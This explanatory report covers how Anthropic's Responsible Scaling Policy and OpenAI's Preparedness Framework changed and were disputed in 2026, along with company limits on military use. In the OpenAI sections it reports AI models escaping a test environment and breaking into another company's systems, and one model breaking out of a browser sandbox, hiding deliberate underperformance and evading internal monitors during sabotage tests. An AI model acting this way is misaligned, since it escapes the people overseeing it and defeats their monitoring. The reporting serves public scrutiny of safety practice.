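Anthropic removed the lower AI research threshold entirely. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, it had said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to identify how a model with the wrong goals might do harm and explain how it had reduced the risk. Anthropic was already publishing a similar analysis for Opus 4.6, so removing the threshold did not stop the work, but it ended the obligation shortly before Anthropic would probably have had to admit that it applied.

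The pause became conditional on rivals in a way that reversed the old default. Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the remaining AI research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and delay until it can, unless it loses its lead.
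- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.

Suppose three developers are close to the threshold and one of them is careless. Anthropic is not far ahead, and not every competitor is careful, so neither commitment applies. The same is true if Anthropic cannot find out how careful its competitors are, which is likely, given how little developers publish about their security. Before February 2026, the promise to pause still held when Anthropic was uncertain about its rivals, but it no longer does. A third commitment, to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it costs no more, explicitly requires no delay.

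Anthropic kept the Level 3 protections and promised to maintain or improve them. It also kept an officer responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report breaches, and a yearly outside review of whether it follows its procedures. It added a roadmap of safety goals, which it grades in public but describes as "not hard commitments", and a risk report, due every three to six months. In the report, Anthropic assesses how dangerous its models are and explains why the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on other developers' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must approve it too.

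Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether each condition is met. No model met the first condition when this version of the policy came out.

Like its predecessors, version 3.0 is voluntary. Anthropic handles its duties under state law in a separate compliance document.

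### The arguments over the change

Anthropic's main reason extends the problem in the two-developer example to the rest of society. It argues that when a careful developer stops alone, everyone else may lose too, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that the plan behind the first RSP had partly failed. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear signal that persuaded other companies and governments to act, but the signals were ambiguous. Models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such a study is complete.

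Anthropic also said that government action had been slower than it expected, and that the higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach. As an example, it cited a RAND report that described the fifth and highest security level as "currently not possible". This example is weaker than it seems, because version 3.0 itself recommends only about the fourth security level for the most dangerous models. Anthropic said it could have defined Safety Levels 4 and 5 to make compliance easy, but had rejected this because it would undermine the spirit of the policy.

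Holden Karnofsky gave a longer defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in which he spoke only for himself. He was concerned about incentives as well as competition. Like Schuett, he thought the cost of a pause gives a company a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. The difficulty over Opus 4.6 shows how a company could put off that declaration without anyone lying, because when the evidence is subjective, an honest evaluator can always find a reason to wait for more.

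Karnofsky expected some people to be upset at the loss of what he called the "binding ourselves to the mast" vibe, a reference to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not give in to the Sirens. He replied that Anthropic had never bound itself in this way, because it had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

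The pause was never unconditional. Both earlier versions had an exception tied to rivals' conduct, and the board could amend either. But Anthropic did not describe it that way in the most prominent places. The executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. A recruit or a legislator who read that sentence would reasonably have expected more than a statement of current intentions. The exception also required a particular event, and Anthropic did not claim that it had happened. Version 3.0 said that the situation the company feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones press on, had not yet arisen. Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected that situation, and the earlier wording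 allowed it to do so on that basis only through a formal amendment.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, cautiously sided with Anthropic, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow in practice. GovAI thought the risk reports and roadmap would make Anthropic more transparent, although both rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. Its main worry was that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. GovAI left open whether the update would do more good than harm, saying this depended on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted.

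### Risk reports and their reviewers

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, has been a harsher critic of how the new system works. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August 2026 report, he complained that Anthropic had at several points conceded versions of his objections without changing its conclusions. He thought it odd to leave hacking out of the main threats. He also noted that the trust had not requested an outside review, though it has had the power to do so since April, and wrote that he would request one "at minimum" the next time.

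Anthropic had sought outside reviews anyway, mostly from METR. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, along with a revised draft whose substance METR expected Anthropic to publish. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's first risk report, published in February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey about the use of the models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also found that people have trouble giving well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

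The roadmap has had mixed results. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of its goals, launching the security research projects and completing an internal report on how better data retention could improve its safeguards. In May, it moved the target date for the first phase of the security projects from 15 May to 30 September because it had put the people and money into more general security improvements, which it expected to improve safety more and sooner. Early discussions had also made it sceptical that one of the more ambitious ideas, running its most sensitive work on isolated networks, would be feasible within one or two years. This may well have been the better use of the staff. Anthropic could move the date because it was only a goal, and it publicly recorded the delay and the reason for it.

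The report published on 14 August covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low in February to low, and disclosed an internal model that it had no plans to release. There was also a failure in the Level 3 safeguards, which every version of the policy since 2025 had promised to maintain. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations for 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Since 2024, the policy had allowed a combination of access controls and monitoring in place of the full safeguards for internal use and sufficiently trusted users. Whether the gap was a breach therefore depends on how far Anthropic could trust the contractors and how else it monitored them.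 Outsiders learned of the gap because Anthropic reported it. Earlier versions of the policy did not require regular public reports on changes in the safeguards, so under them the gap might have stayed private.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August report for METR in October. They called their review relatively lightweight because they had seen only the internal version of the report, not the data behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The policy's rules for a mandatory review are stricter, since they let a reviewer publish anything that is not confidential, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review.

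### The AI research threshold

The threshold that remained after February 2026 went through several definitions. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers were unsure whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the rate of progress in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), released that April. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so two normal years bring 81-fold growth (9 × 9), and a model that helps bring about that much growth in one year has doubled the rate. Doubling the number of researchers, or their output, would usually not be enough to double the rate.

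Anthropic would consider the threshold met if it observed or expected this doubling and the automation of research was plausibly a substantial cause. It would also consider the threshold met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, made the doubling harder to reach. Version 3.1 compared progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. Now progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate the company has seen without such help. If progress would have slowed to half its former speed because the easy discoveries had run out, and AI brought it back to that speed, this would have counted as a doubling in April but not in July. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady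 progress is not a sign of it. That makes sense, but the company raised the threshold five weeks before it published a risk report that depended on that threshold.

In the public version of that report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was not false, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain Anthropic was about it, both of which mattered for judging whether the threshold was near.

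In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning.

METR was in a much better position to judge than it had been in May. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than 11 weeks between August and October. They conducted about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified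 tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

The measurement used an index that combines many capability tests. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. These estimates were too imprecise to settle whether the speedup had passed the threshold of 2. The choice of baseline adds doubt, since the RSP calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, and AI may already have been doing so by 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically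 accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a legitimate safety concern, because a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research would help less careful companies do it. But any company would also want to keep such information from its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive contributed. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers at least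 know what kind of evidence is missing. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, and in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) he suggested that Congress should want to see the full report and could subpoena the company to get it.

### What meeting the threshold triggered

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. An earlier version had told investors that the company "may imminently meet" it. Anthropic based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, pointed out that the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the amended prospectus, said that this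 model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner noted that both statements can be true, because the safety document was about a single model and the prospectus was about where the company's research was heading.

The determination did not require Anthropic to pause. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically sped up AI progress would have needed at least Level 4 security. Without it, Anthropic would have had to stop training and deploying such models unless it could invoke the competitor clause. Under version 3.4, the main consequence is a list of measures in Anthropic's own plan. The company is to complete its security research projects, keep central logs of all critical development work, and use AI to search those logs for signs of sabotage or theft. It is also to assess its models' alignment systematically and find weaknesses in its safeguards better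 than outside bug hunters do. Its risk reports will cover all of this, with at least one outside reviewer. Most of these measures were already goals in its roadmap.

Anthropic's next risk report, due by mid-February 2027, must discuss whether the company meets the standards it recommends to the industry, such as security that can resist attacks by the most capable states. If the company falls short, it must say so, but it does not have to pause.

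It is less clear whether the determination makes outside review compulsory or triggers either promise to delay. The rule on outside review applies to a report that covers a highly capable model, and Anthropic could argue that it does not have one yet, since its determination was about future models. The first promise to delay does cover a model that Anthropic will develop imminently, but it applies only if the company also has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. Such evidence would be hard to get about OpenAI or Google. Anthropic decides both questions. Version 3.4 was still in force on 2 December, when Anthropic last updated its policy page.

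The episode offers some support for Karnofsky's argument about incentives. Once crossing the threshold no longer meant stopping, Anthropic announced that it had crossed it, based on a forecast rather than proof. It did so in a document that exposes the company to legal claims if it misleads investors. A company that had to stop work might have spent months disputing whether 1.9 was close enough to 2. But the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop, not just to announce the crossing. Anthropic has been more open about the danger since it gave up that promise, but it still decides for itself how to respond.

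### Pause commitments at other companies

GovAI had worried that other developers would follow Anthropic's example. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported in its AI Safety Index that four companies had weakened their commitments to pause. For the index, a panel of outside experts gives each company letter grades in several areas, based on its public documents and any questionnaire answers. The institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI. In March 2023 it organised an open letter asking developers to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months, and in 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is public support for it and scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

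An organisation with these aims is likely to treat the loss of a pause commitment as serious, and its choice of what to grade reflects that. The finding about the four companies depends less on the organisation's outlook than the grades do, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy. People can still disagree about what counts as weakening. Karnofsky would say that Anthropic gave up a promise it had always been free to revise. A count of this kind also cannot show whether any company was copying Anthropic, since all of them faced the same rivals and the same lack of federal rules.

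## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and disputes over its wording

Anthropic weakened its promises mainly by publishing new versions of its policy, whereas the main disputes about OpenAI's policy in 2026 were over what the existing text meant. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It created a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group to oversee safety decisions, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025.

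### Risk levels, safeguards and who decides

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It has three "tracked categories" of dangerous capability, each with two levels, High and Critical. A High model makes existing dangers significantly worse, and a Critical model creates a new kind of danger.

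| Category | High | Critical | Safeguards at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice make a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human help | Security controls; misuse safeguards before outside release |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Security controls; misuse safeguards for outside release; misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use |
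| AI self-improvement | Is worth a capable mid-career engineer to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research | Security controls |

Misuse safeguards are aimed at customers, and include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and banning users who keep making them. Other safeguards address misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developers' wishes. OpenAI can meet the misalignment requirement by, for example, monitoring and blocking the model's actions or showing that the model cannot act on its own.

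At the Critical level in every category, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is a pause commitment, but the framework does not define that standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became that capable.

OpenAI studies five other capabilities as "research categories" but has not set High and Critical levels for them. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

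The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends whether to release it. The group also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. But the chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group, which explicitly has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outside testing is largely at OpenAI's discretion.

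In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the advisory group. This change would have limited effect while the same leaders choose the group's members for one-year terms.

### The April 2025 revision and the competitor clause

The second version dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in running the framework. It also dropped persuasion as a category. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported this as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it removed the category because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and could be handled through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

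The first version had a single category for model autonomy, which OpenAI later split into three. Self-improvement remained a tracked category, while long-range autonomy and the ability to replicate became research categories because OpenAI thought it did not yet understand those threats well enough. Ten months after the split, OpenAI defended a release by arguing that the model lacked long-range autonomy, a capability for which the company had set no threshold.

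OpenAI also changed how it judges safeguards. It had previously repeated its capability tests on a model with the safeguards in place, but it now called that approach flawed and said it would assess each safeguard separately. This is reasonable, since a model that refuses to help during a test may still help when jailbroken, but the change leaves more to the advisory group's judgment. OpenAI presented the revision as setting stronger requirements in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

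The revision contains a competitor clause. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that capability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
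- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause is narrower than the one Anthropic adopted in October 2024, which could apply when a rival was only about to cross a threshold. It also requires public acknowledgement, so OpenAI cannot use it quietly without breaching the framework. The other two conditions offer less protection. If the rival's safeguards are very weak, OpenAI's can become quite weak and still be better. OpenAI can also more easily argue that lowering its safeguards adds little to the overall risk when a careless rival already offers the same dangerous help.

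Rivals' conduct can affect a decision even if OpenAI does not invoke the competitor clause. When the advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, among other factors. That part of the framework does not require OpenAI to announce that a rival's behaviour influenced the decision.

OpenAI committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year. In February 2026, it promised to clarify the wording in a future version. That August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised a broader revision covering safeguards throughout training. In September, it was still using the cybersecurity thresholds from April 2025.

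### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing condition

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. In the simulated network test, it passed 80% of the scenarios, up from 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI was not certain that these results made the model High, but took the precaution of treating it as High because it could not rule that out.

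The Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out the misalignment safeguards that this rating required. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's response in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

| The framework's sentence | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when OpenAI deploys a model internally on a large scale, with a reference to Appendix C.2 | The High cybersecurity rating is enough, so GPT-5.3-Codex needed the safeguards. | The model must also have long-range autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it, so the safeguards were not required. |

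In a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI said it had recently realised that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had always meant the safeguards to apply when High capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Those words do appear in the framework, but in the column describing the risk, which explains that a model with both abilities might get past OpenAI's controls and undermine its efforts to manage every other danger. The neighbouring column, which lists the required safeguards, contains no such condition.

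OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose. If the danger comes from a model that is skilled at hacking and can also act alone for long periods, a model without that autonomy needs less protection. The wording was also not perfectly clear to every outsider. In April 2025, long before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave the same interpretation as the Midas Project but qualified it with "probably". But Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the text after the release and found no ambiguity.

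The rest of the framework supports the Midas Project's reading. The entry for long-range autonomy already proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for models that are High in any tracked category. If OpenAI had meant the cybersecurity safeguards to depend on autonomy, the separate requirement in the cybersecurity row would have added little.

The appendix cited in the disputed sentence is stronger evidence, because it already covers models with little autonomy. It says that one way to meet the misalignment requirement is to show, through tests of long-range autonomy, that the model cannot carry out the harmful actions by itself. Under the appendix, then, low autonomy is something OpenAI has to demonstrate when the requirement applies. Under OpenAI's reading, low autonomy means the requirement never applied, so OpenAI did not have to demonstrate it to the same standard.

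This mattered because OpenAI had weak evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability and relied on substitutes. A spokesperson told Nolan that these substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the advisory group, supported its conclusion. But OpenAI also wrote in the card that the model's hacking results were "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and that US government testers had seen the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. This evidence doesn't prove that the model could run a long attack unaided, but it makes it uncertain that the model could not. OpenAI treated that uncertainty as a reason not to apply safeguards, although it had earlier treated uncertainty about hacking ability as a reason to apply them.

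OpenAI did monitor its staff's use of the model, but after the fact, and it conceded in the system card that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. The text therefore supports the Midas Project's reading, and OpenAI probably did not meet the requirement as written. OpenAI may still be telling the truth about what it had intended, but in that case it could have changed the sentence before the release.

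OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### What counts as Critical, and what counts as a halt

The argument about autonomy resumed in July, after two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the attack clearly demonstrated long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

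Some experts went further and argued that OpenAI should have halted development. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, quoted Johnston and two other AI policy specialists who thought the models appeared to be Critical. Johnston conceded that the wording left room for dispute. One test for Critical requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack qualified. A second test omits those words and classes a model as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general goal, but someone still has to judge whether the attack was new enough and the target hardened enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about the rating, and in August it said it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

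OpenAI applied the Critical rating to a later model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating and was pausing any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. It had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. Among other things, the model had broken out of a hardened web browser's protections and taken control of the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were now sufficient and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

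OpenAI slowed development considerably but continued smaller-scale training. Whether that satisfied its promise to "halt further development" depends on when the promise took effect and when OpenAI had specified its safeguards. OpenAI could argue that it did not have to halt before it confirmed the Critical rating, and that by then it had specified the safeguards a Critical model needed. A stricter reader could answer that the framework also requires extra safeguards for models forecast to reach Critical, and that OpenAI had expected to update the framework first. Instead, OpenAI described the new safeguards in announcements and in the model's system card.

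The pauses nonetheless brought what OpenAI called "great cost and delays" to its research, and the company estimated that monitoring a model added about 20% to the computing power needed to run it. The framework probably contributed to these measures, but the Hugging Face attack had given OpenAI separate reasons to improve its security.

### The missing loss-of-control assessments

The September complaint concerned a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published on 28 May 2026 to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law. The newer document copies the Critical threshold for hacking almost word for word as the highest of its three risk tiers, but it omits the promise to halt development. As with Anthropic's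 separate compliance document, this leaves one of OpenAI's strongest promises outside the text it designated as its framework under California law.

The new framework covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had not published tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra in any of these areas. The group noted that OpenAI had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework, which includes no assessment of loss of control. Forlini called the omission striking because recent incidents had drawn attention to the danger. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance, replying that the Preparedness Framework was still the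 basis of its safety work and that the new framework explained how that work fitted particular legal requirements.

| Relevant text in the Frontier Governance Framework | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches. | OpenAI should have published a tier for each area, including loss of control. | Its system cards and safety frameworks share its findings, and the new document explains how existing practices meet the law. |

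The text gives only limited support to the broadest version of the complaint. OpenAI promised to publish details of its assessments, but did not specifically promise a tier number, and it had not defined any tiers for manipulation. For hacking, a reader can infer the tier, because a model rated Critical under one framework fits the description of the top tier in the other.

The complaint is stronger on loss of control. OpenAI wrote that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of this risk, so it could hardly claim that it had not yet begun. Its commitment to assess the risk and publish details still applies, even though OpenAI can cite the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" and a warning that most of the loss-of-control tiers are exploratory. Those qualifications concern how OpenAI uses the tiers.

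OpenAI did publish relevant evidence in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It also reports that Astra could hide deliberate underperformance when researchers pushed it to, and could sometimes evade internal monitors during sabotage tasks. These findings bear directly on the second loss-of-control tier, which covers models that match expert humans on complex work and can reliably avoid detection. "Sometimes" may fall short of "reliably", but OpenAI should have told readers what it had concluded. The Midas Project has the better reading on this point, although its case is weaker than it was over GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI's commitments were vaguer this time. There is no known ruling on the complaint.

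A clearer answer might not have changed the release, because the framework does not assign a specific safeguard to any tier and lets OpenAI decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Who enforces the framework inside OpenAI

No outsider rules on these disputes before a model is released, so much depends on the staff who test the models and can object to a decision. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given responsibility for each risk area to senior staff in existing teams. The company reportedly described this as streamlining before a stock market listing. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and then added OpenAI's denial, in which a spokesperson said that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and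 chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

In both accounts, different people lead the work on different subjects, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. The arrangement does not breach the current Preparedness Framework, which gives the main duties to the advisory group. Specialists may also be better at testing for the danger they know best. Dangers that combine several abilities are harder to handle this way, as in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, which concerned hacking and autonomy together. The spokesperson's list did not include long-range autonomy, so it is unclear who was responsible for it.

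The Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a suspected breach through an internal process and request a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation. OpenAI promises to investigate these reports where appropriate, but it also interprets the framework and decides on any remedy. An employee who thinks management has misread a safeguard requirement can therefore do little within the company if management disagrees.

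## Company limits on military use

Companies also make safety promises about what customers may do with their models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all limited military use of their AI. OpenAI and Google loosened their limits by rewriting their published policies. Anthropic gave up most of its limits in negotiations with the US Department of Defense, but kept two in 2026 at the risk of losing billions of dollars in revenue.

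| Company | Earlier limit | Later limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, changed January 2024 | No activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | No using the service to harm oneself or others, for example to "develop or use weapons" |
| Google, changed February 2025 | No weapons or other technologies mainly meant "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No list of excluded uses, but a promise of "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law and human rights |
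| Anthropic, negotiated from autumn 2025 | A government usage policy with several restrictions | Only two restrictions: no mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare |

### How OpenAI and Google changed their policies

OpenAI replaced its ban on almost all military work with a ban on particular acts. It told reporters that it wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply, and that there were "national security use cases that align with our mission". Its example was a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to secure open-source software, and the old ban did cover harmless work like this. But the new wording leaves a large grey area, since using a model to summarise intelligence for people planning an air strike arguably doesn't count as using a weapon. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against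 drones.

Google made its pledge in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. The pledge always allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. When Google removed it, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The change also made it easier for Google to compete for defence contracts.

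Neither company needed anyone's consent to make these changes.

### What the department demanded

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same maximum value that summer.

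The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. Anthropic's policy for the department's work already allowed more than its commercial policy, including offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon could select and attack a target without a person deciding. Both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department was using Claude.

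In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's staff. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a term allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put similar wording in all its contracts for AI services.

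Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. For example, agencies can buy location and browsing records from data brokers, and a model could combine these into profiles of millions of people. Amodei also offered to help the department switch suppliers if it could not accept the limits.

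On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

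### The government's response and the money at stake

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On its face, this barred defence contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes meant to keep compromised technology out of government systems.

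The next day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, sent Amodei new contract language. He wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

Government lawyers later defended a much narrower ban than the one Hegseth had announced. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the lawyers told the district court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department. They said a contractor could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, unless the department separately objected.

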